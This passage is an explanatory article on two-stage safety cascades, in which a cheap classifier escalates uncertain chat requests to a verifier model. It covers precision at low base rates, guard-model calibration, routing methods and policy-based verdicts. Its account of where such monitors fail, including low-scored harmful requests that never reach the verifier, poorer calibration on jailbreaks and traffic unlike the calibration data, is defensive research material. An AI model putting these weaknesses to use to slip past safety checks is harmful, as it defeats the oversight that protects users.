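# Using a Second Language Model to Judge the Intent and Harmfulness of Uncertain Requests

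## Why a second model is asked about uncertain requests

Some AI services use two classifiers to decide which requests a chat assistant should answer. The first uses little compute and gives every request a risk score. Most requests score low and go straight to the *assistant*, the language model that writes the answers. When the score leaves real doubt, the service sends the request to the *verifier*, a separate language model that uses more compute. The verifier judges how much harm an answer could help cause and what the user probably wants. OpenAI and Anthropic run similar systems, and Google DeepMind has tested one for its Gemini models.

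The *first-stage classifier* is the initial screen, which uses little compute. The classifier and the assistant make up the *primary system*. *Escalation* means sending a request on to the verifier, and the *verdict* is the label or score the verifier returns, sometimes with reasons. A *cascade* is a sequence of classifiers in which only some cases reach the next one, which uses more compute.

The request "How do I get into a Windows laptop without the password?" could come from an owner who has forgotten the password, a repair technician working on a customer's machine, or a thief. A first-stage classifier that scores requests from 0 to 1 might give this one 0.4, because the wording resembles both a request for help with a break-in and many ordinary support questions. A service with only one classifier must either set its refusal threshold below 0.4 and turn away the owner and the technician,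 or set it above 0.4 and answer the thief.

A service with a verifier can postpone the decision. It treats the laptop question as an *uncertain request*, one that the first stage cannot confidently classify as harmless or harmful, and sends it to the verifier with any earlier messages and the service's rules. The verdict might be "low harm, probably a locked-out owner", and the assistant would then explain how to recover the account. If the user had mentioned two messages earlier that the laptop came out of someone else's bag, the verdict could well be that the request is harmful.

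That verdict involves two judgements. *Harmfulness* is how much damage an answer could help to cause, regardless of who asks. *Intent* is what the user means to do with the answer. The laptop question is a *dual-use request* because its answer can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, and all three people type the same words. The second-stage models that OpenAI and Anthropic describe sort text by harmfulness, and estimating intent is an additional, harder step.

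### Rare harm and false alarms

A *false positive* is a harmless request that the classifier judges harmful, as when the service refuses the owner's question, and a *false negative* is a harmful request that it judges harmless. *Precision* is the share of flagged requests that are actually harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags. Both depend on a threshold that the service chooses, and precision also depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all requests that are harmful.

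Harmful requests are usually very rare. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described the moderation classifier they built at OpenAI and reported finding self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. Accuracy means very little at such rates, because a program that labelled every prompt harmless would be right about self-harm 99.96% of the time and catch none of it. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their human labellers, whose agreement with the auditors could look almost perfect because nearly every text was harmless. They switched to auditing small samples with a high share of suspected cases.

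In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. The first stage escalates 95% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones to a second model. The second model then labels 90% of the harmful requests it receives and 2% of the harmless ones as harmful.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 999,000 | | |
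| Escalated by the first stage | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% | 95% |
| Condemned by the verifier | 855 | 999 | 46.1% | 85.5% |

The first stage catches 95% of harmful requests and flags only 5% of harmless ones. But harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so if the service refused everything the first stage flagged, about 98 of every 100 refusals would be mistakes. The verifier cuts wrongful refusals from 49,950 to 999 per million requests, though these still make up slightly more than half of all refusals. With the same two classifiers and a base rate of 0.017%, the figure for hateful threats at OpenAI, only about 13% of refusals would be correct.

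The calculation is easier to follow in odds. The first stage is 19 times as likely to flag a harmful request as a harmless one (95% against 5%), and the verifier is 45 times as likely (90% against 2%). Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 999 by 19 and then by 45 gives 855 to 999, which is the 46.1% probability in the table. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of language-model tools for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), derives the same rule and gives an example in which 5% of findings are real. A first stage that catches 90% of the real findings and flags 30% of the rest has a precision of 0.14. Adding a second stage that catches 85% of the real findings passed to it and flags 10% of the false ones raises the precision to 0.57.

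Multiplying the two stages' error rates is valid only if their errors are independent, and in practice the errors are often correlated, with both stages failing on the same inputs. The invented example avoids this problem by specifying the verifier's error rates on escalated requests, which is also where a real service has to measure them. Rates measured on ordinary traffic may make the verifier look more accurate than it is on escalated requests, because the harmless requests that reach it are ones the first classifier has already misjudged.

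The verifier raises precision but lowers recall. In the example, the system misses 145 of the 1,000 harmful requests. The verifier wrongly clears 95 of them. The first stage lets the other 50 through, so they never reach the verifier. Even a perfect verifier would therefore bring precision to 100% but recall to only 95%.

*Escalate or Close* (2026) shows how low that ceiling can be in a setting outside chat, the sorting of web traffic into attacks and ordinary visits. It put lightweight screens in front of a stronger model called Jev, and each screen forwarded the 20% of traffic that it ranked as most suspicious. On one family of attacks left out of the training data, Jev alone escalated 99%. The cascade escalated 19% behind a screen based on short character or word sequences, and 79% behind ModernBERT, a small language model. Behind a third screen, a set of rules built without any attack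 data, the cascade escalated 97% of this family but only 29% of authentication bypasses, because the rules could not distinguish most of those from normal traffic. These percentages will not carry over to chat messages, but a stronger model will still miss any harmful request that the screen does not forward. This is most dangerous with new kinds of harm, where a lightweight classifier has had nothing similar to learn from.

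### Why the verifier does not read everything

Letting the verifier read all traffic would remove that ceiling, but it would be expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. Even selective use can be expensive. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power in some launches.

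A cheap first stage saves money only if it settles enough requests without the verifier. Let *c* be the cost of the first stage per request, *C* the cost of the verifier per request, and *a* the share of requests that the first stage settles alone. The average request costs *c* + (1 − *a*)*C* with both stages and *C* with the verifier alone, so the first stage saves money when *a* is greater than *c*/*C*. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives this rule for systems that pass questions from cheap answering models to expensive ones, and warns that a cascade can start losing money without anyone noticing if traffic changes and *a* gradually falls. In the invented example, the first stage settles 94.9% of requests. If the verifier costs 100 times as much as the first stage, the average cost falls from 100 units to about 6.

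The most detailed real figures come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which compared several systems that guard Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One system ran a single strong classifier on all traffic and refused 0.038% of it. Another screened all traffic with a smaller model, escalated about 10% to a second classifier, and refused 0.036%. Paid testers found serious vulnerabilities in the two systems at nearly the same rate, two in 226,000 attempts against five in 569,000, though these counts are too small to settle much. The second system clearly used less computation, by a factor of 5.4. Part of that saving came from a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier, which reduced computation threefold by itself, rather than from the two-stage design.

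Anthropic's comparison uses a different baseline from the invented example. The example compares a cascade with a cheap classifier acting alone, and there the second stage greatly improves precision. Anthropic compared a cascade with a strong classifier that read everything, and relative to that classifier the cascade mostly saves money.

In Anthropic's final design, an *activation probe*, a small classifier that reads the assistant's internal activations instead of its text, does the first screening with almost no extra computation. For a month starting in December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in a shadow deployment, where it scored live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, or roughly one in every 110 escalated exchanges. In its public summary, Anthropic reports that the system adds about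 1% to computation, down from 23.7% for the first generation. It also compares escalation to passing a case to a manager, which fits because a flag from the first stage leads only to a closer look. Anthropic can therefore set that stage to flag far more exchanges than it could if every flag meant a refusal.

A cascade may even be more accurate than its second model alone. Kramár and colleagues tested a probe on requests about cyberattacks and passed only the uncertain cases, about 8%, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together, the probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide and overlapped for most settings, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

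The other drawback is delay, because an escalated request needs two model calls in a row and the user waits for both. OpenAI sometimes runs its internal verifier, Safety Reasoner, while the assistant is answering, and steps in afterwards if the verifier finds a problem. The user gets a quick reply but may see part of a harmful answer before the verdict arrives. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a compromise for some higher-risk uses. When activation classifiers detect signs that the assistant is about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the text on its way to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The system then resumes or stops the text.

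### Self-checks and human reviewers

The assistant also judges requests, because its developers train it to handle harmful ones safely, but it expresses that judgement in its answer. OpenAI explains in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it moved away from training the assistant to sort users into good and bad intent, and towards training it to make its output safe whatever the user's intent. An assistant trained this way might tell the laptop's owner how to use the official recovery options and leave out ways around disk encryption. A verifier returns a verdict to the service instead of an answer to the user, and the service can log the verdict, compare it with the first-stage score and overrule it.

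If a service prompts the assistant to check each request before answering it, instead of using a second model, wording that misleads the assistant when it answers may well mislead it when it checks. *Agentic Security* says that two prompts to the same model "are one detector with extra latency" and recommends a second stage that differs in something that matters, such as the company that built it or the kind of evidence it uses. OpenAI takes a step in this direction for biological and chemical risks by training Astra's own refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail together. Separate training probably helps, but a verifier from the same developer as the assistant may still share some of its blind spots.

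Human reviewers are slower than either model, but they may have more evidence to work with. At one minute per request, a person would need about 850 hours to review the 50,900 escalated requests in the example, and about 31 hours to review only the 1,854 that the verifier judges harmful. Both are too slow for a user who expects a reply in seconds, so manual review suits cases where a decision can wait. At OpenAI, accounts that cross set risk thresholds for biological, chemical or cyber misuse go to deeper automated review and "in certain cases" to manual review. This review can lead to a ban, and the evidence can include repeated attempts over time. A verifier given a single laptop question has no such record unless the service supplies it.

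### From trained classifiers to written policies

Kramár and colleagues trace cascades in machine learning back to a 2001 paper by Viola and Jones. The models used in them have changed considerably since OpenAI described its moderation classifier in 2022. Markov and colleagues trained that classifier on labelled examples to recognise eight categories of undesired content, including harassment and self-harm. This type of classifier learns the policy only from labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining it. In December 2023 Inan, Upasani and colleagues, in *Llama Guard*, used a language model for the same task. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on three quarters of about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses, and tested it on the rest. The model takes the list of forbidden categories as part of its input and returns "safe" or "unsafe", with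 the categories violated. A developer can change the list without retraining, and can check the user's message and the assistant's reply separately, which Inan and colleagues found that none of the existing moderation tools allowed. By 2025 OpenAI was using models that read a full written policy and reason about how it applies to the case, and it released open versions as gpt-oss-safeguard. Astra's safeguards, as OpenAI described them in September 2026, use both types of model. Fast classifiers check every conversation for biological, chemical or cybersecurity topics, and a reasoning model reviews whatever any of them flags.

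## Which requests are sent to the verifier

The service needs a rule for acting on the first-stage score. Under a *threshold rule*, it escalates every request that scores above a set level to the verifier and answers the rest. Under a *band rule*, it sets two levels. It answers requests that score below the lower level, refuses those above the upper level, and escalates those in between. Anthropic uses a threshold rule with its probe, while Kramár and colleagues used a band rule in their cyberattack experiment.

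### Confident mistakes

Suppose the threshold rule escalates every request that scores above 0.2, and the band rule escalates only those between 0.2 and 0.9. Both escalate the laptop question, which scored 0.4, but they differ on very high scores, which can be wrong. For example, a programmer asks how to kill a child process in Linux, and a crude classifier scores the question 0.97 because of the words "kill" and "child". The threshold rule sends it to the verifier, which should clear it easily, but under the band rule the assistant refuses. Very low scores can also be wrong. A stalker posing as a parent asks how to share a phone's location without constant notifications, and the same classifier scores the question 0.03. Under both rules, the assistant answers without consulting the verifier.

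| Request | First-stage score | Threshold rule | Band rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but scored high | 0.97 | Verifier can clear it | Service refuses |
| Harmful and scored high | 0.97 | Verifier can confirm it or wrongly clear it | Service refuses |
| Uncertain | 0.40 | Verifier decides | Verifier decides |
| Harmful but scored low | 0.03 | Assistant answers | Assistant answers |

In the invented example of a million requests, the first stage used a threshold rule and escalated 950 harmful and 49,950 harmless requests. Suppose 300 of the harmful ones and 500 of the harmless ones scored above 0.9. A band rule would refuse all 800 without consulting the verifier. If the verifier's error rates are the same at every score, this would catch 30 harmful requests that the verifier would have cleared, but wrongful refusals would rise from 999 to 1,489. The verifier would read only 1.6% fewer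 requests, because harm is rare and few requests score near the top. A band rule makes more sense where very high scores are almost always right, or where the service does not want to let the verifier overturn a strong warning.

Neither rule escalates the stalker's question, which scores 0.03. The service could lower its threshold to 0.02, but it would then also escalate every harmless request that scores above that, which might be a large part of its traffic.

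### Measures of uncertainty

A band rule needs a measure of how uncertain a score is. The simplest measure is the distance between the score and the threshold at which the service would refuse if it had no verifier. If that threshold is 0.5, a score of 0.4 is 0.1 away and a score of 0.03 is 0.47 away, so the service first escalates the request that scored 0.4.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If *p* is the probability that a request is harmful, the entropy is

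*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy reaches its maximum of 1 bit at *p* = 0.5 and falls to 0 at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1. The laptop question, at *p* = 0.4, has an entropy of 0.529 + 0.442 = 0.971 bits, and a request at *p* = 0.03 has 0.194 bits. With only two labels, entropy ranks requests by how close *p* is to 0.5, so a rule that escalates everything above 0.5 bits is a band rule with limits at about 0.11 and 0.89. Entropy doesn't depend on the service's threshold. If the service would refuse everything above 0.2, its closest decisions are near 0.2, but a request at 0.5 still has higher entropy.

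The service can also escalate a request when two small classifiers label it differently, or when one classifier gives different labels to several paraphrases of it. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that safety scores can change when a text is reworded without a change in meaning, and that they change more in smaller models, which are the most likely choice for a first stage. Paraphrasing can therefore expose some unreliable scores, but each paraphrase requires an extra classifier run. Neither method detects an error when all the labels are wrong in the same way, as can happen when two classifiers have correlated errors.

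Distance and entropy both rely on *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 3% of the requests it scores at 0.03 are harmful, and the service can decide whether that risk is acceptable. If 20% of them are actually harmful, the entropy calculated from the score is still 0.194 bits, so the service still answers them.

### How well calibrated guard models are

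A *guard model* is a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe, such as Llama Guard. Researchers usually measure its calibration with the *expected calibration error*. They sort predictions into bins by confidence (the probability the model gives to the label it chose), take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

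ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of predictions in bin *m* and *N* is the total. Suppose a guard makes 80 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, of which 80% are right, and 20 with an average confidence of 60%, of which 55% are right. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine open guard models on 12 benchmarks. Six of the nine can classify users' prompts, and their average calibration error on ordinary prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. The main problem was overconfidence. Most predictions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%. The error also varied widely between datasets.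 Llama Guard's was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on a set of harmful prompts from HarmBench, so a confidence band chosen on one could be badly misplaced on the other.

Calibration was worse on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. WildGuard still classified these well, with an *F1 score* (which combines precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. The other five guards had errors between 40.4% and 69.3%. A service that relied on these guards' confidence scores would be misled most on requests from users trying to get past it.

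The threshold rule lets the verifier correct a confident false positive but not a confident false negative. Liu and colleagues tested three versions of Llama Guard and found usually higher false negative rates than false positive rates. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% of the harmful ones and flagged 4.4% of the harmless ones. Most of its predictions were also highly confident, so many of the harmful prompts it missed probably scored too low for either rule to send them to the verifier.

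Other models err in the opposite direction, and a single calibration figure may not show this. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general language models as moderators and found pooled calibration errors from 12.7% for OLMo-2-7B to 36.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama flagged too much, with an error of only 3% on harmful items but 73% on harmless ones. OLMo had the lowest pooled error of the ranked models but missed more harmful content than any of the others. By calibration error alone, OLMo would look like the best first stage, but a verifier would never get to correct its misses.

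Some more recent guards are better calibrated. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a calibration error of 4.3% for a guard that outputs only a label. Another guard wrote out its reasoning before the label, and 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. With scores like these, a band rule has almost nothing to escalate, and a service cannot fine-tune a threshold. When the false positive rate (the share of harmless requests flagged) was held at 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) adds a measure well suited to escalation, the share of all examples that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guards it tested, but their confidence was less reliable than that of the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, which had an average calibration error of 8.75%.

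### What recalibration can repair

The standard repair is *temperature scaling*, which divides a guard's raw score for each label, or logit, by a constant *T* before the scores are converted to probabilities. A *T* above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5. With *T* = 2, a probability of 0.97 becomes 0.85 and a probability of 0.03 becomes 0.15. Liu and colleagues chose *T* on one dataset and applied it to the others, which lowered Llama Guard's average error on prompts only slightly, from 28.5% to 26.3%. When *T* was instead chosen on 100 examples that resembled the test data, the error on that dataset fell from 28.6% to 19.9%.

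Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores. A service that escalates the 10% of requests closest to 0.5 will escalate the same requests with or without it. The method makes the probabilities better calibrated on average, but a harmful request that scored lower than most harmless ones will still score lower than them.

*Contextual calibration* can change which requests are nearest the middle of the score range. It measures the guard's bias on an input with no content, such as a single space, and corrects later scores for it. WildGuard, for example, gave a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe. Contextual calibration lowered the average error on prompts for five of the six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

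Poor calibration can also make a service escalate too much. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a policy in which a guard decides alone when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise defers to a person or a stronger model. A version trained without the paper's calibration method looked very accurate on the cases it decided, but those were easy ones, and it would have deferred most cases. A cascade's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of requests it escalates.

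### A band around the median

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used a band rule that does not require accurate probabilities. Their first stage was a probe on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, which they assumed the service already ran as its assistant. They ranked a pool of requests by probe score and sent the *k*% closest to the median to a language model (for *k* = 20, those between the 40th and 60th percentiles). For these requests, they averaged the probe's score and the language model's to get the final score. They used the median because the probe's scores were generally too low, so the scores most likely to be wrong were not centred on 0.5.

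When a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B read only the 40% of cases nearest the median, the cascade did as well as the same model reading every case, measured by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. With a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest language model tested, the cascade came close to that model's accuracy with a fraction of the compute but did not exceed it. The probe alone was not enough, because at a false positive rate of 1% it caught 43% of the positive cases, while the best language model caught 55%.

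These results show how well a cascade can sort conversations by their stakes, but they are not direct evidence of how well it can recognise malicious intent. The probe was meant to detect *high-stakes* interactions, in which the assistant's output could have serious real-world consequences. A patient who describes chest pain is in a high-stakes conversation without wishing anyone harm, and two of the six test datasets consist of clinical notes and conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4o supplied the labels, and a check against human annotators found substantial agreement.

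The test data were also easier than the requests a verifier would see in practice. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each example from 1 to 10, then removed those rated 4 to 7 and any that GPT-4o rated with confidence below 8. This made the labels clearer but removed many of the ambiguous cases that a band rule is meant to escalate. When they wrote difficult prompts by hand, they found errors in both directions. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" until they deleted the word "emergency". It could also give a lower score to a request for instructions on harassing people when that request followed one for a Barcelona itinerary.

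McKenzie and colleagues advise against using the median band in a deployed system, where a high-stakes label would serve to flag the case for further checks. The band is also a poor choice when harm is rare. Half of their examples were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the two classes. In the invented example, only one request in 1,000 is harmful, so the median request is an ordinary harmless one. The threshold rule escalates 50,900 requests, all in the top 5.1% of scores, and a band around the median would have to cover about 90% of the traffic to reach any of them.

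### Predicting when the verifier will help

Even perfectly calibrated uncertainty describes only the first stage. The verifier can be uncertain about the same request, and escalating it then costs money without improving the decision. The first stage can also give a confident but wrong score that the verifier would correct. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a small *router* to find the requests on which a larger model would correct a smaller one.

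Two guards classified the examples in WildGuardMix, a labelled set of prompts and responses. Each example then got a second label, which was 1 if only the large guard was right and 0 otherwise. The small guard was always Llama-Guard-3-1B, which has about one billion parameters, and the large one was either Llama-Guard-3-8B or IBM's Granite-Guardian-3-8B. One example labelled 1 was a question about the quickest way to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*, with an answer about hiding it in a closet. The small Llama guard classified the exchange as harmful and the large one classified it as safe.

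On the WildGuardMix test data, the small guard had an F1 of 0.67 and the large Llama guard 0.71. A hypothetical perfect router, which sends the large guard only the examples where it would correct the small one, would have reached 0.81 while sending only 5.1% of the examples. It beats the large guard because it keeps the small guard's answer wherever only the small guard is right.

The real router has to predict this without access to the correct label. It is a small neural network that takes as input the small guard's internal representation of the last token, which the guard has already computed. Examples labelled 1 were scarce, so Lee and colleagues added seven paraphrases of each example and balanced the two labels during training. They compared the router with a rule that called the large guard whenever the small guard's entropy exceeded 0.5 bits. The table gives each method's F1 at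 identifying requests where the large guard would correct the small guard's judgment, which is different from F1 at detecting harm.

| Large guard | Test data | Entropy rule | SafeRoute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | Average of six datasets | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | OpenAI moderation data | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Granite-Guardian-3-8B | Average of six datasets | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Granite-Guardian-3-8B | OpenAI moderation data | 0.36 | 0.33 |

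SafeRoute did better on five of the six datasets with either large guard. The exception both times was the OpenAI moderation dataset published by Markov and colleagues. Lee and colleagues do not explain this result, but they warn that the router depends heavily on how well its training data represent the requests it will receive. Recalibrating the small guard did not fix the entropy rule's poor performance. Temperature scaling halved the rule's average score with the Llama pair, from 0.35 to 0.17, probably because it moved many more requests above the fixed cut-off of 0.5 bits.

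Better routing also reduced delay. With the Llama pair, SafeRoute detected harm about as well as the large guard alone and added less latency than any entropy rule, because the entropy rules often called the large guard when it could not help. With Granite as the large guard, SafeRoute was still faster on OpenAI's moderation data and HarmBench, but some entropy rules improved harm detection slightly more on those two datasets.

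Lee and colleagues also proved a limit on how much imperfect routing can increase the cascade's average loss. If the router makes the wrong choice with probability *P*, the loss exceeds that of perfect routing by at most *M*√*P*, where *M* measures how far the two guards' losses typically differ. Reducing wrong choices from 4% to 1% lowers the limit from 0.2*M* to 0.1*M*. The entropy rule cannot achieve perfect routing, because even a perfectly calibrated small guard provides no information about when the large guard is right. SafeRoute's router has to learn this indirectly, since its only input is the small guard's representation. Adding the large guard's representation made routing more accurate, but the system then ran slower than the large guard alone.

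### Predicting how much the verifier will help

SafeRoute's label does not distinguish a small correction from a large one. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, replaced it with a continuous quantity, the *delegation value*:

*v* = *P*(correct label, according to the verifier) − *P*(correct label, according to the probe).

The delegation value is the probability the verifier gives the correct label minus the probability the safety probe gives it. If a request is high-stakes and the probe gives that label 0.3 while the verifier gives it 0.9, the value is +0.6. If the verifier gives it only 0.1, the value is −0.2, and replacing the probe's score with the verifier's would make the result worse. Calculating the value requires the correct label, so a service can do it only for labelled examples. Pona and colleagues therefore trained a second probe to predict the value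 from the same internal activations that the safety probe uses. The service escalates a request when the predicted value is above a threshold, regardless of the safety probe's score.

The new method was compared with the median band of McKenzie and colleagues, using their synthetic training data and four of their test datasets, so these results also concern high-stakes interactions rather than malicious intent. The median band always escalated a fixed share of each batch of 128 requests. The new method decides whether to escalate each request as it arrives and can leave part of its budget unused.

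Two cases show where the methods differ when each may escalate 20% of requests. In the first, a medical assistant for practitioners received a wrist scan report that the dataset labels low-stakes. The safety probe correctly scored it 0.051, but the verifier scored it close to 1.00. The delegation value was −0.95, because the verifier would have turned a correct result into an error. The baseline ranked the report the 24th most uncertain of 128 requests and escalated it. The second probe predicted a delegation value of −0.66, so the new method kept the safety probe's score.

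In the second case, a conversation about damaging someone's car, the assistant explained how to puncture a tyre. The safety probe confidently but wrongly classified the conversation as low-stakes. The verifier correctly scored it close to 1.00, for a delegation value of +1.00. The baseline ranked the conversation 100th in uncertainty and did not escalate it, but the new method did. The threshold and band rules would both have missed the safety probe's error. The second probe could catch it because it does not depend on the safety probe's score.

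The average gains are smaller. With Gemma-3-27B as the verifier and a 35% budget, the new method beat the baseline by 4.0 AUROC points and 2.8 percentage points of accuracy. Nearly all of this improvement came from the predicted delegation value. When Pona and colleagues used it to rank requests in batches, with the same fixed quota as the baseline, the gains were 3.8 and 2.8 points. The two methods also differ in whether the verifier's score replaces the probe's or is averaged with it, but the new method still did better when both used the same rule.

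The baseline wasted many calls on ToolACE, a set of interactions with software tools, where the verifier added the least on average. At a budget of 20%, it escalated 35.3% of the ToolACE examples but only 11.4% of the examples from Anthropic's dataset of harmful conversations, where the verifier added the most. The new method escalated 7.5% of the ToolACE examples and 31.8% of the Anthropic examples.

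Pona and colleagues also tried a weak verifier, Llama-3.2-1B, which was less accurate overall than the safety probe. The verifier made the average result worse on all four datasets, but the second probe still identified groups of requests on which the verifier helped. At a 35% budget, the gains were 4.4 AUROC points and 6.6 points of accuracy. With an 80% budget, the method still escalated only about 35% of requests, while the baseline escalated the full 80% and was less accurate. The benefit on the clinical notes was uncertain because, in one of three training runs, escalation made the average result worse for the requests the method selected.

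The second probe's predictions are far from exact. Their rank correlation with the true delegation value was 0.33 for the strong verifier and 0.57 for the weak one, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Another test used a simpler probe to compare the continuous value with a yes-or-no target equivalent to SafeRoute's. At a 50% budget, the continuous target improved AUROC by 1.2 points with the strong verifier and 2.6 with the weak one. At budgets of 10% and 20%, the differences were small and mixed, so a service that escalates only a few requests might do as well with the yes-or-no target. Both targets depend on the verifier's outputs, so a service that replaces its verifier will probably need to retrain the router or second probe.

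### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

A service still has to choose the predicted value above which it escalates. If it tries several thresholds on held-out data and picks one that escalates 30% of requests, that threshold might escalate 34% of later traffic, because a small sample may be unrepresentative. Pona and colleagues use a statistical test to allow for this. Suppose the budget is 30% and a threshold escalates 130 of 500 held-out requests. If the true rate were 30%, a count of 130 or lower would occur only about 3% of the time, so the threshold passes a test that allows a 10% risk of error. A threshold that escalates 145 requests (29%) fails, because a count that low would occur about a third of the time.

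The method tests thresholds in order, starting with the one that escalates the fewest requests, and stops at the first one that fails. Among those that pass, it chooses the one with the best accuracy or AUROC on separate data. This guarantees, with a probability of at least 90%, that the true escalation rate will stay within the budget. Over 500 random splits of the data, the basic form of the test exceeded a 30% budget in 8.6% of trials with the strong verifier and 6.6% with the weak one.

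The same procedure can guarantee a minimum accuracy and then minimise the number of verifier calls. Pona and colleagues required at least 80% accuracy, again with a 10% risk of failure. Their method missed this target in 5.6% of 500 trials, while choosing a threshold by its observed accuracy alone missed it in 43.6%. But the statistically tested thresholds sent an average of 45.2% of requests to the verifier, compared with 20.8% for the untested ones, and in about a third of the trials the method could not certify any threshold.

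Both guarantees assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the calibration data. The 500 trials could not test this assumption, because every trial split the same pool of examples. Real traffic changes when a service gains new users or people learn a new jailbreak, and attackers have a reason to make their requests unlike the calibration data. The service may then exceed its budget or miss its accuracy target, and the original test would not detect this. It would need to recalibrate on recent requests.

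The accuracy guarantee is hard to carry over to live traffic because harmful requests are rare. An 80% target is meaningful when half the examples are positive, but on live traffic a system that approves every request would meet it. The service would need a guarantee on recall instead, and could test that only on harmful examples. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the service would have to label about 500,000 randomly sampled requests to find 500 harmful ones.

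## How the verifier reaches a verdict on harm

For each escalated request, the service sends the verifier a set of rules and a text to judge, and the verifier returns a verdict in a format the service chose in advance. OpenAI has published these details for gpt-oss-safeguard, the open version of its internal verifier.

### What the verifier reads and returns

The service puts its policy in the *system message*, the part of the input that holds the operator's instructions, and the text to judge in the *user message*. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends dividing the policy into instructions, definitions, criteria for allowed and forbidden content, and a few examples close to the boundary. A short invented policy for the laptop question might read:

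Under a policy on unauthorised device access, the verifier decides whether a text asks for or gives help with accessing a device without its owner's agreement. It returns 1 (violation) or 0 (allowed), the deciding rule, a confidence level and a one-sentence reason. Rule A1 allows the text if the user owns the device or has the owner's agreement. Rule A2 allows it if the user does not say whose device it is and ordinary account recovery would answer the question. The text is a violation under rule V1 if the conversation indicates that the device belongs to someone who has not agreed, and under rule V2 if the text explains how to defeat disk encryption or hide the access from the owner. If an A rule and a V rule both apply, the V rule decides the verdict. For example, "I forgot my PIN over the holidays" is a 0 under A1, and "How do I read my flatmate's files while he's at work?" is a 1 under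 V1.

The verifier's verdict on "How do I get into a Windows laptop without the password?" depends on how much of the exchange the service sends it.

| What the verifier reads | Deciding rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | A2 | 0, medium confidence |
| The question and an earlier message saying that the laptop came out of someone else's bag | V1 | 1, high confidence |
| The question and a draft answer that explains how to get around disk encryption | V2 | 1, high confidence |

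The verifier cannot determine from the question alone whose laptop it is, so it relies on rule A2, in which the policy writer chose to give such users the benefit of the doubt. A verdict of 0 means that the request fits A2, but the user could still be a thief. If another service replaced A2 with a rule that forbids these requests until the user explains, the same verifier would return 1 for the same question.

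The message about the bag changes the verdict only if the service sends it to the verifier. If the service also sends a draft answer, the verifier can judge what the user would receive, but it has to wait for the assistant to write the draft. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, OpenAI uses its internal verifier, Safety Reasoner, to check the output step by step as the system produces it.

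gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before the verdict, in a separate channel that the service can log. The service can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. With more effort the model considers more sections of the policy and how they interact, and it takes longer. The verdict itself can be a single digit, a digit with the category violated, or a fuller record like the one in the invented policy. In OpenAI's example of a full record, the confidence is the word "high" rather than a probability, so a service that wanted to weigh it against the first-stage score would have to turn it into a number. OpenAI recommends the full record for difficult cases, because a model that must justify its decision tends to reason more carefully.

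The guide also recommends that policies avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", state which rule takes priority in a conflict, and send unclear cases to manual review. In OpenAI's early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens (words or parts of words) worked best, although the model could give reasonable results with about 10,000. A service can include several policies in one call, but each added policy slightly lowers accuracy.

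### Learning from examples or reading a policy

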